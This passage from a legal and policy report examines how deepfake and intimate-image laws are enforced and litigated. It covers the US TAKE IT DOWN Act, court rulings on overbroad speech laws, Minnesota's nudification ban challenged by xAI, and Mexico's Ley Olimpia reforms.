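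The cases against the other two defendants Beck counts are more typical of what the act added. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two men with publishing deepfakes on adult websites. The US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and the other about 113 albums showing about 50. Many of the women were actresses, singers or politicians, but the second man is also accused of posting deepfakes of people who were not public figures. Neither man is accused of a campaign of threats, so cyberstalking charges would have been harder to bring.

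In June the Justice Department used the act to seize two web domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which hosted hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos of famous women. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Seizing domains may prove to be the act's most practical use, because one warrant stopped more publication than dozens of individual prosecutions would have. The operators can register a new domain, but the arrest makes that less likely.

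Some seizures of this kind do not depend on the act. In October 2026 American and French authorities shut down two domains that sold hacked intimate images of young women and girls. The US Department of Justice's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) does not mention the act, and the site also sold child sexual abuse material, which was illegal long before the act passed. State prosecutors have also seized sites. In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced the seizure of 12 sites with sexual fakes of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026).

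### What the FTC has done

On 11 May 2026, eight days before the removal duty began, the FTC sent reminders of it to at least 15 large technology companies. On 20 May it warned a dozen companies that appeared to be breaking the law, though it had not formally decided that they were. These companies offered AI tools for altering images and seemed to have no proper way for victims to request removal, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. The FTC's letter to nudify services told each company to contact the agency within 48 hours and discuss a plan to comply.

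The removal duty fits nudify services badly, though they are a natural target, because the act covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. An app that makes a fake and hands it to one customer may have nothing on public display to remove, and the victim may not know the picture exists. The letters could still work as a threat, especially against services that also run public galleries, but a duty on tool makers, like Minnesota's, would be more direct.

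The FTC does not seem to have sued any platform under the act so far. In late September it was still publishing advice on how to report platforms that miss the deadline. The lack of lawsuits does not necessarily mean enforcement is weak, because platforms handle removals themselves. If the large ones now answer requests within two days, the duty is working and the FTC has little to do. The act would be much easier to judge if platforms had to publish how many requests they received, how many they granted and how long they took.

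### Set against how common the harm is

The counts of enforcement are small and have large gaps:

| Action | Known total | As of |
|---|---|---|
| People charged with a crime under the federal act | at least 3 | July 2026 |
| Convictions under the federal act | at least 1 | September 2026 |
| FTC reminder letters | at least 15 | May 2026 |
| FTC warning letters | 12 | May 2026 |
| FTC lawsuits against platforms under the act | none known | September 2026 |
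| Charges and convictions under state deepfake laws | no national count | |
| School suspensions and expulsions over deepfakes | no national count | |

The missing state figures matter most because states handle nearly all crimes by young people and most crimes by adults. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether the 46 states with laws on sexual deepfakes use them regularly or rarely.

Surveys suggest that the harm is widespread among teenagers. Louk cites a 2024 survey by Thorn, a child protection organisation, in which one in eight people aged 13 to 20 personally knew a victim of a sexual deepfake. In another survey that year, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 15% of high school students, or about 2.3 million, had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone at their school during the 2023–24 school year.

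Neither figure counts victims, because many students hear about the same case. If about 100 students hear about each case, 2.3 million students would imply 23,000 cases in a year, or 4,600 if 500 hear about each. Some of what students hear will also be rumour, but even a tenth of the lower figure would be 460 cases a year in American high schools alone, far more than the federal cases could cover. Media and research counts are also incomplete. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 report that found only about 600 affected students at nearly 90 schools worldwide.

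The federal cases also differ from the ones that prompted the law. A classmate made the fakes of Berry, whereas the three defendants are adults accused of targeting many victims, and the seized sites mostly showed famous women. Federal prosecutors have reason to start with the most prolific offenders, because each case stops more harm, but that leaves the typical school case to local officials.

Mithani found little information about what happens to the teenagers responsible. Researchers at Stanford University pointed to two prominent cases in which prosecutors charged minors with felonies, but a police officer told them that the local county attorney had little interest in charging minors who shared nudes. The severity of some laws may contribute to this reluctance. Louisiana's law on AI-made child sexual abuse material sets a minimum of five years in prison whatever the offender's age.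 Lindsay Hawthorne of Enough Abuse, a group that works against child sexual abuse, told Mithani that if prosecutors must choose between an adult penalty and none, most will choose none.

Some states have tried intermediate responses. A 2025 South Carolina law sends minors with no related record to family court and recommends counselling. Florida treats a first offence of harassing someone with intimate images as a misdemeanour and a second as a felony, but a first offence is also a felony if the offender profits from the images. Both laws followed a model bill from MyOwn Image, an organisation founded by a survivor of this kind of abuse. Massachusetts directs adolescents to an education programme about the law and the effects of sexting.

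Supporters of tougher penalties cite a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, in which people who had shared intimate images without consent named the threat of jail as one of the strongest deterrents. This is weak evidence for harsh sentences for teenagers, because the respondents were describing what might have stopped them, and a threat of jail deters only people who know about it and expect someone to carry it out. A milder penalty that schools and prosecutors used might deter more pupils than a five-year minimum that they avoid using.

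## Court rulings on deepfake and online abuse laws

Judges have struck down laws on cyberbullying and election deepfakes for restricting too much speech, while state high courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images. Striking down a law ends its use against everyone, unlike a prosecutor's decision not to use a law that seems too harsh. The rulings are useful evidence on overbreadth, because a judge has to work out what the wording covers beyond the case that inspired it.

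### The tests that American judges use

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments from restricting speech, including pictures and videos, with a few exceptions such as threats, defamation, obscenity and sexual images of real children. Speech does not lose this protection just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. The First Amendment can therefore protect a deepfake even though it is false.

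Judges first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what the speech expresses. A ban on loudspeakers that criticise the mayor is content-based, for example, while a ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral. A content-based law must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law is narrowly tailored, meaning that no milder rule would work as well. Most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only that the government have a substantial reason and that the law not burden much more speech than necessary. Lawyers in these cases therefore spend much of their effort arguing about which test applies.

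People can normally challenge a law only as it applies to them. In speech cases, the overbreadth doctrine also lets a court strike down a law that covers a lot of protected speech compared with the conduct it may properly ban. The reasoning is that cautious people will keep quiet rather than risk a trial, so the harm to them would never come before a judge. A defendant can therefore win even when a better law could punish the conduct. For example, if police use a ban on "annoying" messages to charge someone who sent death threats, the charge may fail because the same ban covers a rude email to a councillor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made these challenges harder by requiring the challenger to set out the law's full range of uses and show that a substantial share of them are unconstitutional.

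Section 230, which shielded Backpage from liability for its users' posts, governs who is responsible for speech and overrides conflicting state laws. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend made fake profiles of Herrick on Grindr, a gay dating app, and sent more than a thousand strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick sued Grindr, and a federal appeals court held in 2019 that Section 230 barred most of the case. Section 230 has exceptions, including one for federal crimes. It also doesn't cover material that the company itself creates, so it probably protects the maker of an image generator less than it protects a message board.

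### Laws passed after teenagers' suicides

Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself in October 2006 after someone posing as a boy called Josh Evans on the social network MySpace befriended her and then turned on her. Lori Drew, the mother of a former friend, had helped create the fake account. Local prosecutors found no state crime that fit, but federal prosecutors charged Drew under a computer-hacking law, arguing that the account broke MySpace's terms of service. A judge threw out the resulting convictions in 2009 because that theory would also make criminals of a multitude of ordinary internet users.

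In 2008 Missouri's legislature extended the state's harassment law, which had covered only letters and phone calls, to other kinds of communication. One new clause made it a crime to recklessly frighten or distress someone aged 17 or under without good cause, which fitted Meier's case well. Another banned knowingly making "repeated unwanted communication" to anyone, whatever the purpose or effect.

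The state's supreme court struck down the second of these clauses in *State v. Vaughn* (2012). Prosecutors had accused a man of repeatedly phoning his former wife, so the case did not involve teenagers or social media. The court noted that the clause would make it a crime for picketers to continue after someone told them to stop. It upheld a further clause, which required that the defendant intend to frighten or distress the victim and that the victim react as a person of average sensibilities would. The clause it struck down was the one that went furthest beyond the facts of Meier's case, and nobody in *Vaughn* challenged the clause modelled on that case.

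Congress considered the Megan Meier Cyberbullying Prevention Act in 2008 and 2009, which would have set a prison term of up to two years for "severe, repeated, and hostile" electronic messages meant to distress someone. Critics thought it would cover angry blog posts, and it never passed.

Nova Scotia went further than Missouri. The Canadian province passed its Cyber-safety Act in May 2013, a month after 17-year-old Rehtaeh Parsons died following a suicide attempt. Other pupils had passed around a photo of what she said was a rape when she was 15. The act defined cyberbullying as electronic communication that someone intended, or should have expected, to cause distress or to damage another person's self-esteem or reputation, among other harms. Truth was not a defence. A justice of the peace could grant an alleged victim an order without the accused person knowing about the hearing.

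Canadian judges let a government limit expression if the limit is reasonable, which requires, among other things, that the law impair the freedom as little as reasonably possible. *Crouch v. Snell* (2015), which tested Nova Scotia's Cyber-safety Act, arose from a dispute between two former business partners, one of whom had obtained an order against the other. The judge struck down the whole act with immediate effect and called its definition of cyberbullying a "colossal failure". The definition would have covered an honest bad review of a restaurant, since the reviewer should expect it to hurt the owner's reputation.

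Nova Scotia's replacement, the Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act, came into force in July 2018. It requires malice or recklessness, gives the accused person notice, allows a public interest defence and explicitly covers intimate images. In one early case, a judge ordered a man and his partner to pay his former wife $85,000 over a campaign of Facebook posts. The new law is narrower and better targeted, since a shared sexual image was at the centre of Parsons's case and the 2013 act covered such images only through its general definition. But victims in the province had no such law for two and a half years, which shows that an overbroad law can harm the people it is meant to protect as well as those it silences. Existing criminal law was also more useful than the quick passage of the 2013 act suggests. The police at first declined to pursue a case over the photo, but two young men later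 pleaded guilty to child pornography offences.

In 2010, legislators in Albany County, New York, made cyberbullying a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. Police arrested a 16-year-old, Marquan M., who had made a Facebook page with photos of classmates and captions about their sex lives. In *People v. Marquan M.* (2014), New York's highest court struck down the law by five votes to two. The court agreed that a government could ban the cyberbullying of children if it defined the offence properly. But this law also protected adults and companies, and covered any electronic message meant to "annoy" that had no legitimate purpose. The court noted that the law could apply to a phone call meant to annoy an adult. The two dissenting judges would have removed the worst wording and kept the rest, as Missouri's court had done.

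All three laws had trouble because they defined the offence mostly by how a message makes someone feel. That is understandable after a suicide, since the harm was emotional and the individual messages may have looked petty. But people also distress and annoy each other in break-ups, politics and journalism, so such a definition covers much ordinary communication unless the law also requires malice or a child victim, or is limited in some other way.

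### Laws against sharing real intimate images

The high courts of four states have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, which define a particular kind of picture and a particular way of obtaining or sharing it. The courts in Vermont (*State v. VanBuren*, 2018), Minnesota (*State v. Casillas*, 2020), and Indiana (*State v. Katz*, 2022) found that the laws passed strict scrutiny. The Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny in *People v. Austin* (2019), reasoning that the law depended on privacy and lack of consent and that the pictures were legal to share when the person agreed.

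The courts stressed much the same features of these laws. The person in the picture must be identifiable, must not have consented to the sharing, and usually must have had a reasonable expectation that the picture would stay private. The sharer must have known, or should have known, that there was no consent. The laws make exceptions for purposes such as police work, medical treatment or matters of public interest. The courts also thought that nude pictures of a private person contribute little to public debate, which made it easier to find that privacy outweighed the speech.

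The Illinois court upheld the state's law even though, unlike Vermont's, it does not require intent to harm. The defendant, Bethany Austin, had found nude photos that a neighbour had sent to Austin's fiancé. She sent copies to his family to explain why the engagement had ended and to defend herself against gossip. Two judges dissented.

The limits in these laws can also leave a victim unprotected. In Vermont, a woman had sent nude photos to a man she used to date, and the defendant got into his account and posted them publicly. After upholding the statute, the court ruled in 2019 that prosecutors could not show that the woman had a reasonable expectation of privacy, because she and the man were no longer in a relationship, and the defendant went free. The privacy requirement helped save the law partly by excluding cases like this one, which most people would think the law should cover.

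None of the four rulings involved fake images, and some of the features that helped these laws survive review do not apply to fakes. Someone can make a deepfake from a public photo, in which nobody expected privacy. Indiana's law, as the court reviewed it, covered only pictures that the victim had given to the offender or that the offender had taken in the victim's presence, so it did not cover fakes. A legislature that extends such a law to deepfakes has to drop or rewrite these requirements and rely on others, such as lack of consent and a realistic likeness, to keep the law narrow.

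### Election deepfakes

Political speech gets the strongest protection, and laws on election deepfakes have fared worse in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated voice of Vice President Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying so. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. Two bills on election deepfakes were already before the state legislature, and Newsom signed them that September.

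The first, AB 2839, let people sue over deceptive AI-made content about candidates and elections in the months around a vote. It allowed parody only with a label at least as large as any other text in the video, and on a small screen that label could cover the picture. In October 2024, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025. The second, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content that users reported. Mendez ruled, also in August 2025, that Section 230 overrides it because it would hold platforms responsible for what their users post. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

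The California scandal was unusual among those here because the video that prompted the governor's promise was lawful speech. The state could not address the case that had made people angry without passing a law that was bound to run into legal trouble.

Minnesota's election deepfake law is older, from 2023. It still stands, but no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional. The text is reprinted in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. It applies only if the sharer knows, or has good reason to know, that the material is a deepfake. A state or local candidate who breaks the law loses the nomination or office.

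Kohls sued there too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reshared Musk's unlabelled copy. In February 2026 the federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, upheld a refusal to block the law. It held that Kohls could not sue, at least on the evidence so far, because the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and labelled parodies do not qualify. Franson, who argued that the law made her habit of sharing political videos a crime, could sue but had waited sixteen months to do so. The court noted that she had voted for the law and so knew about it from the start.

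According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the attorney general's misinformation expert cited an article that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge excluded the expert's declaration. The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear the case, and the trial court is holding it for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., the owner of the social network X. In that suit, the judge let a Section 230 claim go ahead while the constitutional questions were on hold.

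The satirical website the Babylon Bee challenged a 2024 Hawaii law against recklessly spreading deceptive AI media about candidates in election years without a disclaimer. A federal judge struck down the law in January 2026.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the states' election deepfake laws in 2024 and found that most were too broad and a few too narrow. Satirists can challenge a law that is too broad, but hardly anyone can challenge one for missing the most common harm, so a law that is too narrow could stand for decades without a judge reviewing it. A law limited to video, for example, would not cover the best-known American case, the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay at home.

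### Minnesota's ban on nudification technology

Minnesota's newest deepfake law regulates the companies that make the tools. Legislators considered a version in 2025, before the scandal over Grok's bikini pictures, and passed the law in spring 2026 by 197 votes to one. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the hearings. Three women told a House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made fake pornographic images of them and dozens of others. He made one of the images from a family photo on a private Facebook account.

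The law bars companies from letting users "nudify" people. That means altering or generating an image to show "an intimate part not depicted in an original unaltered image" of an identifiable person, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the person shown. The law exempts work that depends on substantial human skill, such as editing a photo by hand. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use, and victims can sue.

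xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. MPR News' *Elon Musk’s company sues Minnesota over new law to bar manipulated images* (2026) reports that the company accepts that Minnesota probably has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and sharing nude fakes without consent. It argues that the law also covers a lot of satire and harmless art, and its complaint includes pictures of President Trump and Musk in scant clothing to make the point. Fortune (2026) adds two further objections. The law has no safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to prevent these images, and it applies even if the person in the picture agreed to it or made it.

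The dispute over the definition is about the term "intimate part". Minnesota borrowed its meaning from the state's sexual assault law, where it includes the inner thigh. That makes sense in a law about touching people without consent, but in a law about pictures it covers much of what people show at a beach. The state replies that the ban concerns what someone chose to reveal in a particular photo. A swimmer photographed in trunks has made that choice, while someone photographed in a suit and then shown in trunks has not. xAI considers this breadth the most excessive part of the definition, but it is also the part that best fits the Grok scandal, since Minnesota's law, unlike the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, probably covers a fake of a woman in a bikini.

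The state argues that the realism requirement excludes parodies because nobody would believe them, and it cites the Kohls case in support. This is a fair answer to concerns about satire but an incomplete one, because the reading in Kohls depended on his labels. A realistic, unlabelled picture of a shirtless senator could be both satirical and believable, to which the state replies that satirists can use Photoshop.

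It gives a similar answer on consent, that adults who want a nude picture can take one. This argument is weaker, because the other image laws survived largely on account of their consent requirements. A better defence would be that a consent exception is easy to abuse, since an app could add a box for users to tick. The anti-violence group RAINN gave legislators material citing a study in which fewer than half of nudify apps asked about consent.

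The law's lack of a consent exception also affects which test applies. Minnesota calls the law content-neutral because it regulates what a tool can do, and argues for intermediate scrutiny, though it says the law would also pass strict scrutiny. But whether a use of the tool breaks the law depends on what the picture shows. Illinois's court could treat its image law as content-neutral partly because the same picture was legal with consent, which is not true under Minnesota's law. The state's brief also cites *Casillas* as showing that intimate images shared without consent are unprotected speech, but Minnesota's court declined to put them outside the First Amendment. It upheld the law in that case because its limits were tight enough to pass strict scrutiny.

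The lack of any requirement about the company's knowledge may matter most. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the contents, because sellers would then stock only what they had read and the public would lose access to lawful books as well. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, made a similar argument about AI in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He said that a company facing liability of half a million dollars per image, whatever precautions it takes, may withdraw the whole tool. Kosseff thought that xAI had strong arguments, but that Minnesota was better placed than California because its law does not target political speech.

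In its reply, Minnesota cites xAI's own statement that in 2026 the company had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests had followed. The state argues that this proves xAI knows what its product does, and adds that xAI can switch the feature off. The figures help xAI because they show it polices its users, but they also help the state because the policing did not stop the images. A bookseller can read the books, but xAI's tool produces pictures far faster than anyone could check them. That could be an argument for requiring reasonable safeguards, as Arkansas does, which would punish careless companies and spare careful ones. Minnesota would lose some deterrence, because companies would keep arguing about what is reasonable.

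xAI also says that existing laws are enough, including the federal act and Minnesota's own law against sharing sexual deepfakes. The state answers that these laws apply only after someone has made an image and that, according to RAINN, more than half of victims do not know who made theirs. This is the state's best argument. Narrow tailoring requires a milder rule to work as well, and a law against individuals works badly if nobody can find them.

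Other groups have taken both sides on Minnesota's nudify ban. All Rise News reports that the Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the free-speech group FIRE had concerns about the law's reach. The US Justice Department filed a statement in August that took no side on whether to block the law, but argued that it goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). These arguments are consistent with the president's order to challenge state AI laws.

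The rulings so far have mostly been about timing. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban, writing in a two-page order that a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). On 4 September he refused again, finding that the public interest favoured the state "steeply" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026), but he left the constitutional questions, which he called complex, for later. He also declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, 2026).

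On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold while xAI appeals, which he had refused to do (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was a single sentence without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Eight months earlier the same court had upheld a refusal to block the election law because Franson had sued too late. The judges may have thought xAI's shorter delay was excusable or its case stronger, but outsiders can't tell which. In early November, Kosseff wrote in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* (2026) that the appeal might settle what state of mind an AI company must have to be liable.

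During the two months the law was in force, xAI changed Grok for users in Minnesota, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). Before the law took effect, the company had warned that it would limit its service in the state, including lawful uses such as restoring family photos. This is the reaction that Kosseff described, although a company in the middle of a lawsuit also has a reason to make the law look burdensome.

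### Which laws reach a court

These cases cannot show what share of online abuse laws are unconstitutional. Twenty-eight states have laws on political deepfakes, and the federal challenges described here concern only three of them. Satirists and free-speech lawyers choose to challenge the laws they are most likely to beat, so two defeats in three cases probably overstate the flaws in the other laws. A law that nobody has challenged may be well written, or prosecutors may never have used it against anyone who could afford a lawyer.

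The criminal cases are a little more representative, because defendants such as Vaughn, Marquan M. and Austin had to fight whatever statute the prosecutor used. But their cases reached a high court only because prosecutors brought charges and someone paid for the appeals. Courts are therefore least likely to examine the laws that officials enforce least.

Comparisons within a single state or province are more informative. Missouri's court struck down one clause of the law passed after Meier's death and upheld another, and Nova Scotia's second act added the limits its first lacked. In each place, the same death prompted both the good and the bad wording, so the scandal alone can't explain the difference. Haste might explain it, since Nova Scotia wrote its first act in about a month and took nearly two years to replace it. But Missouri took a year and a half after Meier's death and still passed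 an overbroad clause.

Legislators in other states are likely to notice how the Minnesota case turns out, since Hinkle found that states copy more from laws that courts have upheld, and most of all from those upheld by their own federal appeals court. The Eighth Circuit covers seven states, including Minnesota and Arkansas. If its judges decide that Minnesota needed to consider what the company knew, Arkansas's rule on reasonable safeguards would look much more attractive to the other five.

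## Mexico's Ley Olimpia: its text, its case files and its critics

Fanarraga found that American lawmakers often attach a victim's name to a bill they already have. Mexico's Ley Olimpia, or Olimpia Law, instead began with a victim, Olimpia Coral Melo, who went to the authorities, learned that no law applied, and campaigned until there was one. Her campaign produced Mexico's rules on digital violence, the Latin American legal term for abuse through technology, chiefly the sharing of intimate images without consent. Other countries in the region have since used those rules as a model.

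### From Puebla to the federal code

In 2014 a former partner shared an intimate video of Coral Melo on social media without her consent, according to Pérez Nazario's *Estudio de caso*, a study from the Universidad Veracruzana. When she went to the public prosecutor in Puebla, officials mocked her and told her there was no crime to pursue because whoever shared the video had done it for free. That year she took a proposal for a new offence to the state congress, which passed one in 2018.

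The feminist network behind the campaign, the National Front for Sorority, then lobbied other state legislatures one at a time to recognise digital violence in their laws on violence against women and to add an offence to their criminal codes. By early November 2020, 16 of the 32 states (counting Mexico City) had done so. The spread of American deepfake laws raised the question of whether legislatures were learning from one another or copying. Mexico's state legislators may have paid little attention to one another, because the same activists took the same demands to every capital.

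The federal Senate passed its version that month with 87 votes in favour (Vocero, 2020) and sent it back to the Chamber of Deputies because senators had added a section on "media violence". Congress completed passage in April 2021. The decree, published in the official gazette as *Decreto por el que se adicionan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial, 2021), took effect on 2 June and gave the states 180 days to adapt their own laws. Pérez Nazario counts 29 states where the conduct is now a crime.

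"Ley Olimpia" is a nickname for a set of reforms, not the title of a statute, as *Ley Olimpia*, an explainer from Mexico's national university (UNAM), also points out. Coral Melo's name does not appear in the federal decree. Assessing whether the Ley Olimpia works therefore means assessing some thirty criminal codes and a federal law on violence against women.

Seven years passed between the video and the federal reform, which doesn't fit the theory that alarm makes legislators hasty. The drafts also changed a good deal. The deputies' first version would have counted insults, threats and hate messages as digital violence, much as Nova Scotia's failed act did, but Senate committees cut the definition back to sexual images. Both drafts appear in *Cuadro para observaciones*, a table of objections that the Mexican digital-rights group R3D wrote while the Senate was still working on the bill.

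### The federal offence

Article 199 Octies of the Federal Criminal Code makes it a crime to disclose, share, distribute or publish images, videos or audio with the intimate sexual content of an adult without that person's consent. It is also a crime to film, record, photograph, print or make such material without consent. Someone who secretly makes a sexual video of a partner therefore commits the offence even if nobody else ever sees it.

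The sentence is three to six years in prison, plus a fine of 500 to 1,000 times a daily unit that the government updates each year. The minimum is longer than the two-year maximum that the American TAKE IT DOWN Act sets for publishing images of an adult. Judges can also raise both ends of the range by up to half, to between four and a half and nine years, in any of these situations:

- the offender is a spouse, a present or former partner, or someone the victim trusted;
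- the offender is a public official on duty;
- the victim could not understand what was happening or could not resist;
- the offender profited or gained some other benefit;
- the victim self-harmed or attempted suicide as a result.

The list closely fits Coral Melo's case. Officials in Puebla turned her away because nobody had made money from the video, but the federal code doesn't require profit for a conviction and only lengthens the sentence when there is one. The first item probably covers most ordinary cases, since the person who shares an intimate image has often received it from someone who trusted them. If so, the aggravated sentence would apply in most cases.

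The offence lacks several of the limits that helped American laws on intimate images survive in court. It applies even if the victim did not expect the picture to stay private, and it has no exception for matters of public interest. A reporter who published a photo proving that a judge had traded rulings for sex would have no defence in the text of the offence. The text also does not mention knowledge. R3D wanted Congress to add the word "knowingly", to protect people who could not tell that the person in the picture had not agreed, but Congress left it out. The code's general rules define intent as knowing the elements of the crime, so a court should acquit someone who honestly thought a woman had posted the clip herself, though that person might have to make the argument as a defendant.

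R3D also objected that the victim has no say in whether a case goes ahead. In Mexico, prosecutors can pursue some crimes only if the victim files a formal complaint, called a *querella*. The decree contains no *querella* clause, so prosecutors can pursue the federal offence on their own initiative. This gives a former partner less to gain by bullying the victim into dropping the case. But R3D warned that an investigation she never asked for could lead more strangers to watch the video and ask her about it. Both concerns are reasonable, and Congress could have addressed them by requiring a complaint but letting prosecutors continue if they found signs of threats.

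### Orders to remove the images

The decree also lets a prosecutor or judge order a platform, website or individual to block or delete material connected with an investigation. The official must identify the company hosting the material, give the material's exact web address and ask for a copy to be kept as evidence. The platform must tell the user who posted the material why it is disabling it. Within five days a judge holds a hearing and confirms, changes or cancels the order.

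Under the American removal duty, a victim writes directly to the platform, and officials get involved only if the platform ignores the request. Mexico's procedure should produce fewer false removals, because someone with legal training reviews each request and a judge checks the result. But the victim needs an official who is willing to act, and one of them has to find the address of every copy. R3D noted that the orders do not cover services that only link to the material. It added that many victims only want the images removed, which they can often get done faster by writing to the company, because many companies already ban such images. It proposed that the national women's institute set up units to help victims do this, but the decree includes none.

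The free-expression objection mainly concerns how far these orders reach. An official can issue one in a case of digital violence or of "media violence", which the decree defines as any act in any medium that, among other things, "directly or indirectly" promotes sexist stereotypes and harms women, including psychologically. A television comedy about a silly housewife might qualify. Media violence is not a crime under the decree, but R3D feared that officials could use the orders to censor such a programme. It wanted to limit the orders to sexual images and require the judge to consider the public interest. The final text did neither, and it widened the definition of digital violence to include any intentional act that harms a woman's privacy or dignity through technology. R3D had complained that the earlier definition left out stalking and impersonation, but it had proposed different wording.

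R3D was criticising a draft, so its warning was a prediction based on no cases. The requirement that the material be connected with an investigation also limits the danger. Counting the orders and sorting them by the kind of material they removed could test the prediction.

### How the state codes differ

Most victims never encounter the federal offence, because state prosecutors handle ordinary crimes between private people and apply their own state's code. Guanajuato's offence, in force since June 2019, is called "harm to privacy" (*afectación a la intimidad*). San Luis Potosí and Sinaloa use "violation of sexual privacy", the same name as the federal offence. A researcher who counted complaints of violation of sexual privacy across Mexico would therefore miss every case in Guanajuato.

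Sinaloa's article 185 Bis C goes further than the federal code by mentioning artificial intelligence. It defines AI as applications, programs or technology that analyse photographs, audio or video and offer automatic adjustments to alter them. That definition fits a phone camera's filter better than a program that generates a picture from a written request. Mexico's Supreme Court upheld the article by a majority, and El Reportero de la Comunidad reports that the justice who drafted the ruling thought it succeeded in widening the means by which people can commit the offence. The definition's vagueness about generated images is a bigger problem than its breadth, which does little harm because using a filter is a crime only if the result is sexual and the person shown did not agree.

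Other states are changing their penalties. *Aprueban endurecer castigo por difundir contenido íntimo* (Monsivais Preciado, 2026) reports that a committee of the San Luis Potosí congress voted in October 2026 for tougher punishment under the state's article 187. *Retos para erradicar la violencia de género digital en México* (Saurez Gracia, 2026), a law student's thesis from Bogotá, lists these differences between states among the main obstacles to enforcement. The thesis relies on documents rather than interviews or case files, so it shows that the laws differ but not that victims fare worse in some states than in others.

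### Whether the law covers AI-made images

The federal law on violence against women defines digital violence to include "real or simulated" images. Congress passed the criminal code offence in the same decree, but the offence does not include those words. A defence lawyer could argue that Congress deliberately left fakes out of the crime. Avendaño Gálvez (2026) asks whether the federal concept of digital violence makes justice easier or harder to get, and this mismatch is one way it could make justice harder to get.

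Article 199 Nonies applies the same penalties when the published material does "not correspond" to the person identified in it. Legislators may have been thinking of a stranger's video with the victim's name attached, but the wording also covers a fake nude posted as a picture of a classmate. The article covers only sharing, so it does not apply to people who make fakes and keep them. To prosecute them, the prosecutor would have to rely on the ban on "making" sexual material "of a person", and a court would have to decide whether a real face on an invented body counts.

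Public explanations of the law in Mexico differ on whether it covers manipulated images. The education ministry (SEP) tells pupils in its infographic *Ley Olimpia* (2024) that the law punishes sharing "real or altered" content. The news site Data Noticias reported that undressing people with AI is already a crime under the federal code. But Milenio reported a governing-party deputy's argument that the federal code does not explicitly cover manipulated images and that people who make them go unpunished.

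Congress is trying to settle the matter by writing AI into the federal offence. The deputies' committee on artificial intelligence reported a bill to do so in August 2025 (Gaceta Parlamentaria, *Dictamen con proyecto de decreto*, 2025). The Chamber of Deputies later approved such a reform unanimously, according to the newspaper El Cronista, whose headline wrongly credited the whole Congress. In September 2026 the bill was still in Senate committees, according to *Senado analiza tipificar como delito el uso de imágenes íntimas con IA* (Rodríguez, 2026). It would make it a crime to generate, simulate or edit intimate material with AI or editing software if a real adult is identifiable or realistically represented. The bill would therefore cover people who make fakes but keep them private, which the American federal act does not.

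According to Rodríguez, the bill would set a sentence of four to eight years for generating material with AI. If so, making a fake could bring a longer sentence than publishing a real video like Coral Melo's, and that difference is hard to defend. A separate part of the bill would punish realistic sexual images of children whether or not they depict a real child.

### The polytechnic case

The case behind much of this activity began in October 2023 at a business school of the National Polytechnic Institute in Mexico City. Students said a classmate in the marketing programme had photographed them without consent, used AI to remove their clothes from the pictures and sold the images, partly through Telegram. The press calls him Diego N because Mexican media usually withhold accused people's surnames. Generación Universitaria's *IPN expulsa a alumno que editaba fotos de compañeras con IA* reports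 that the institute expelled him.

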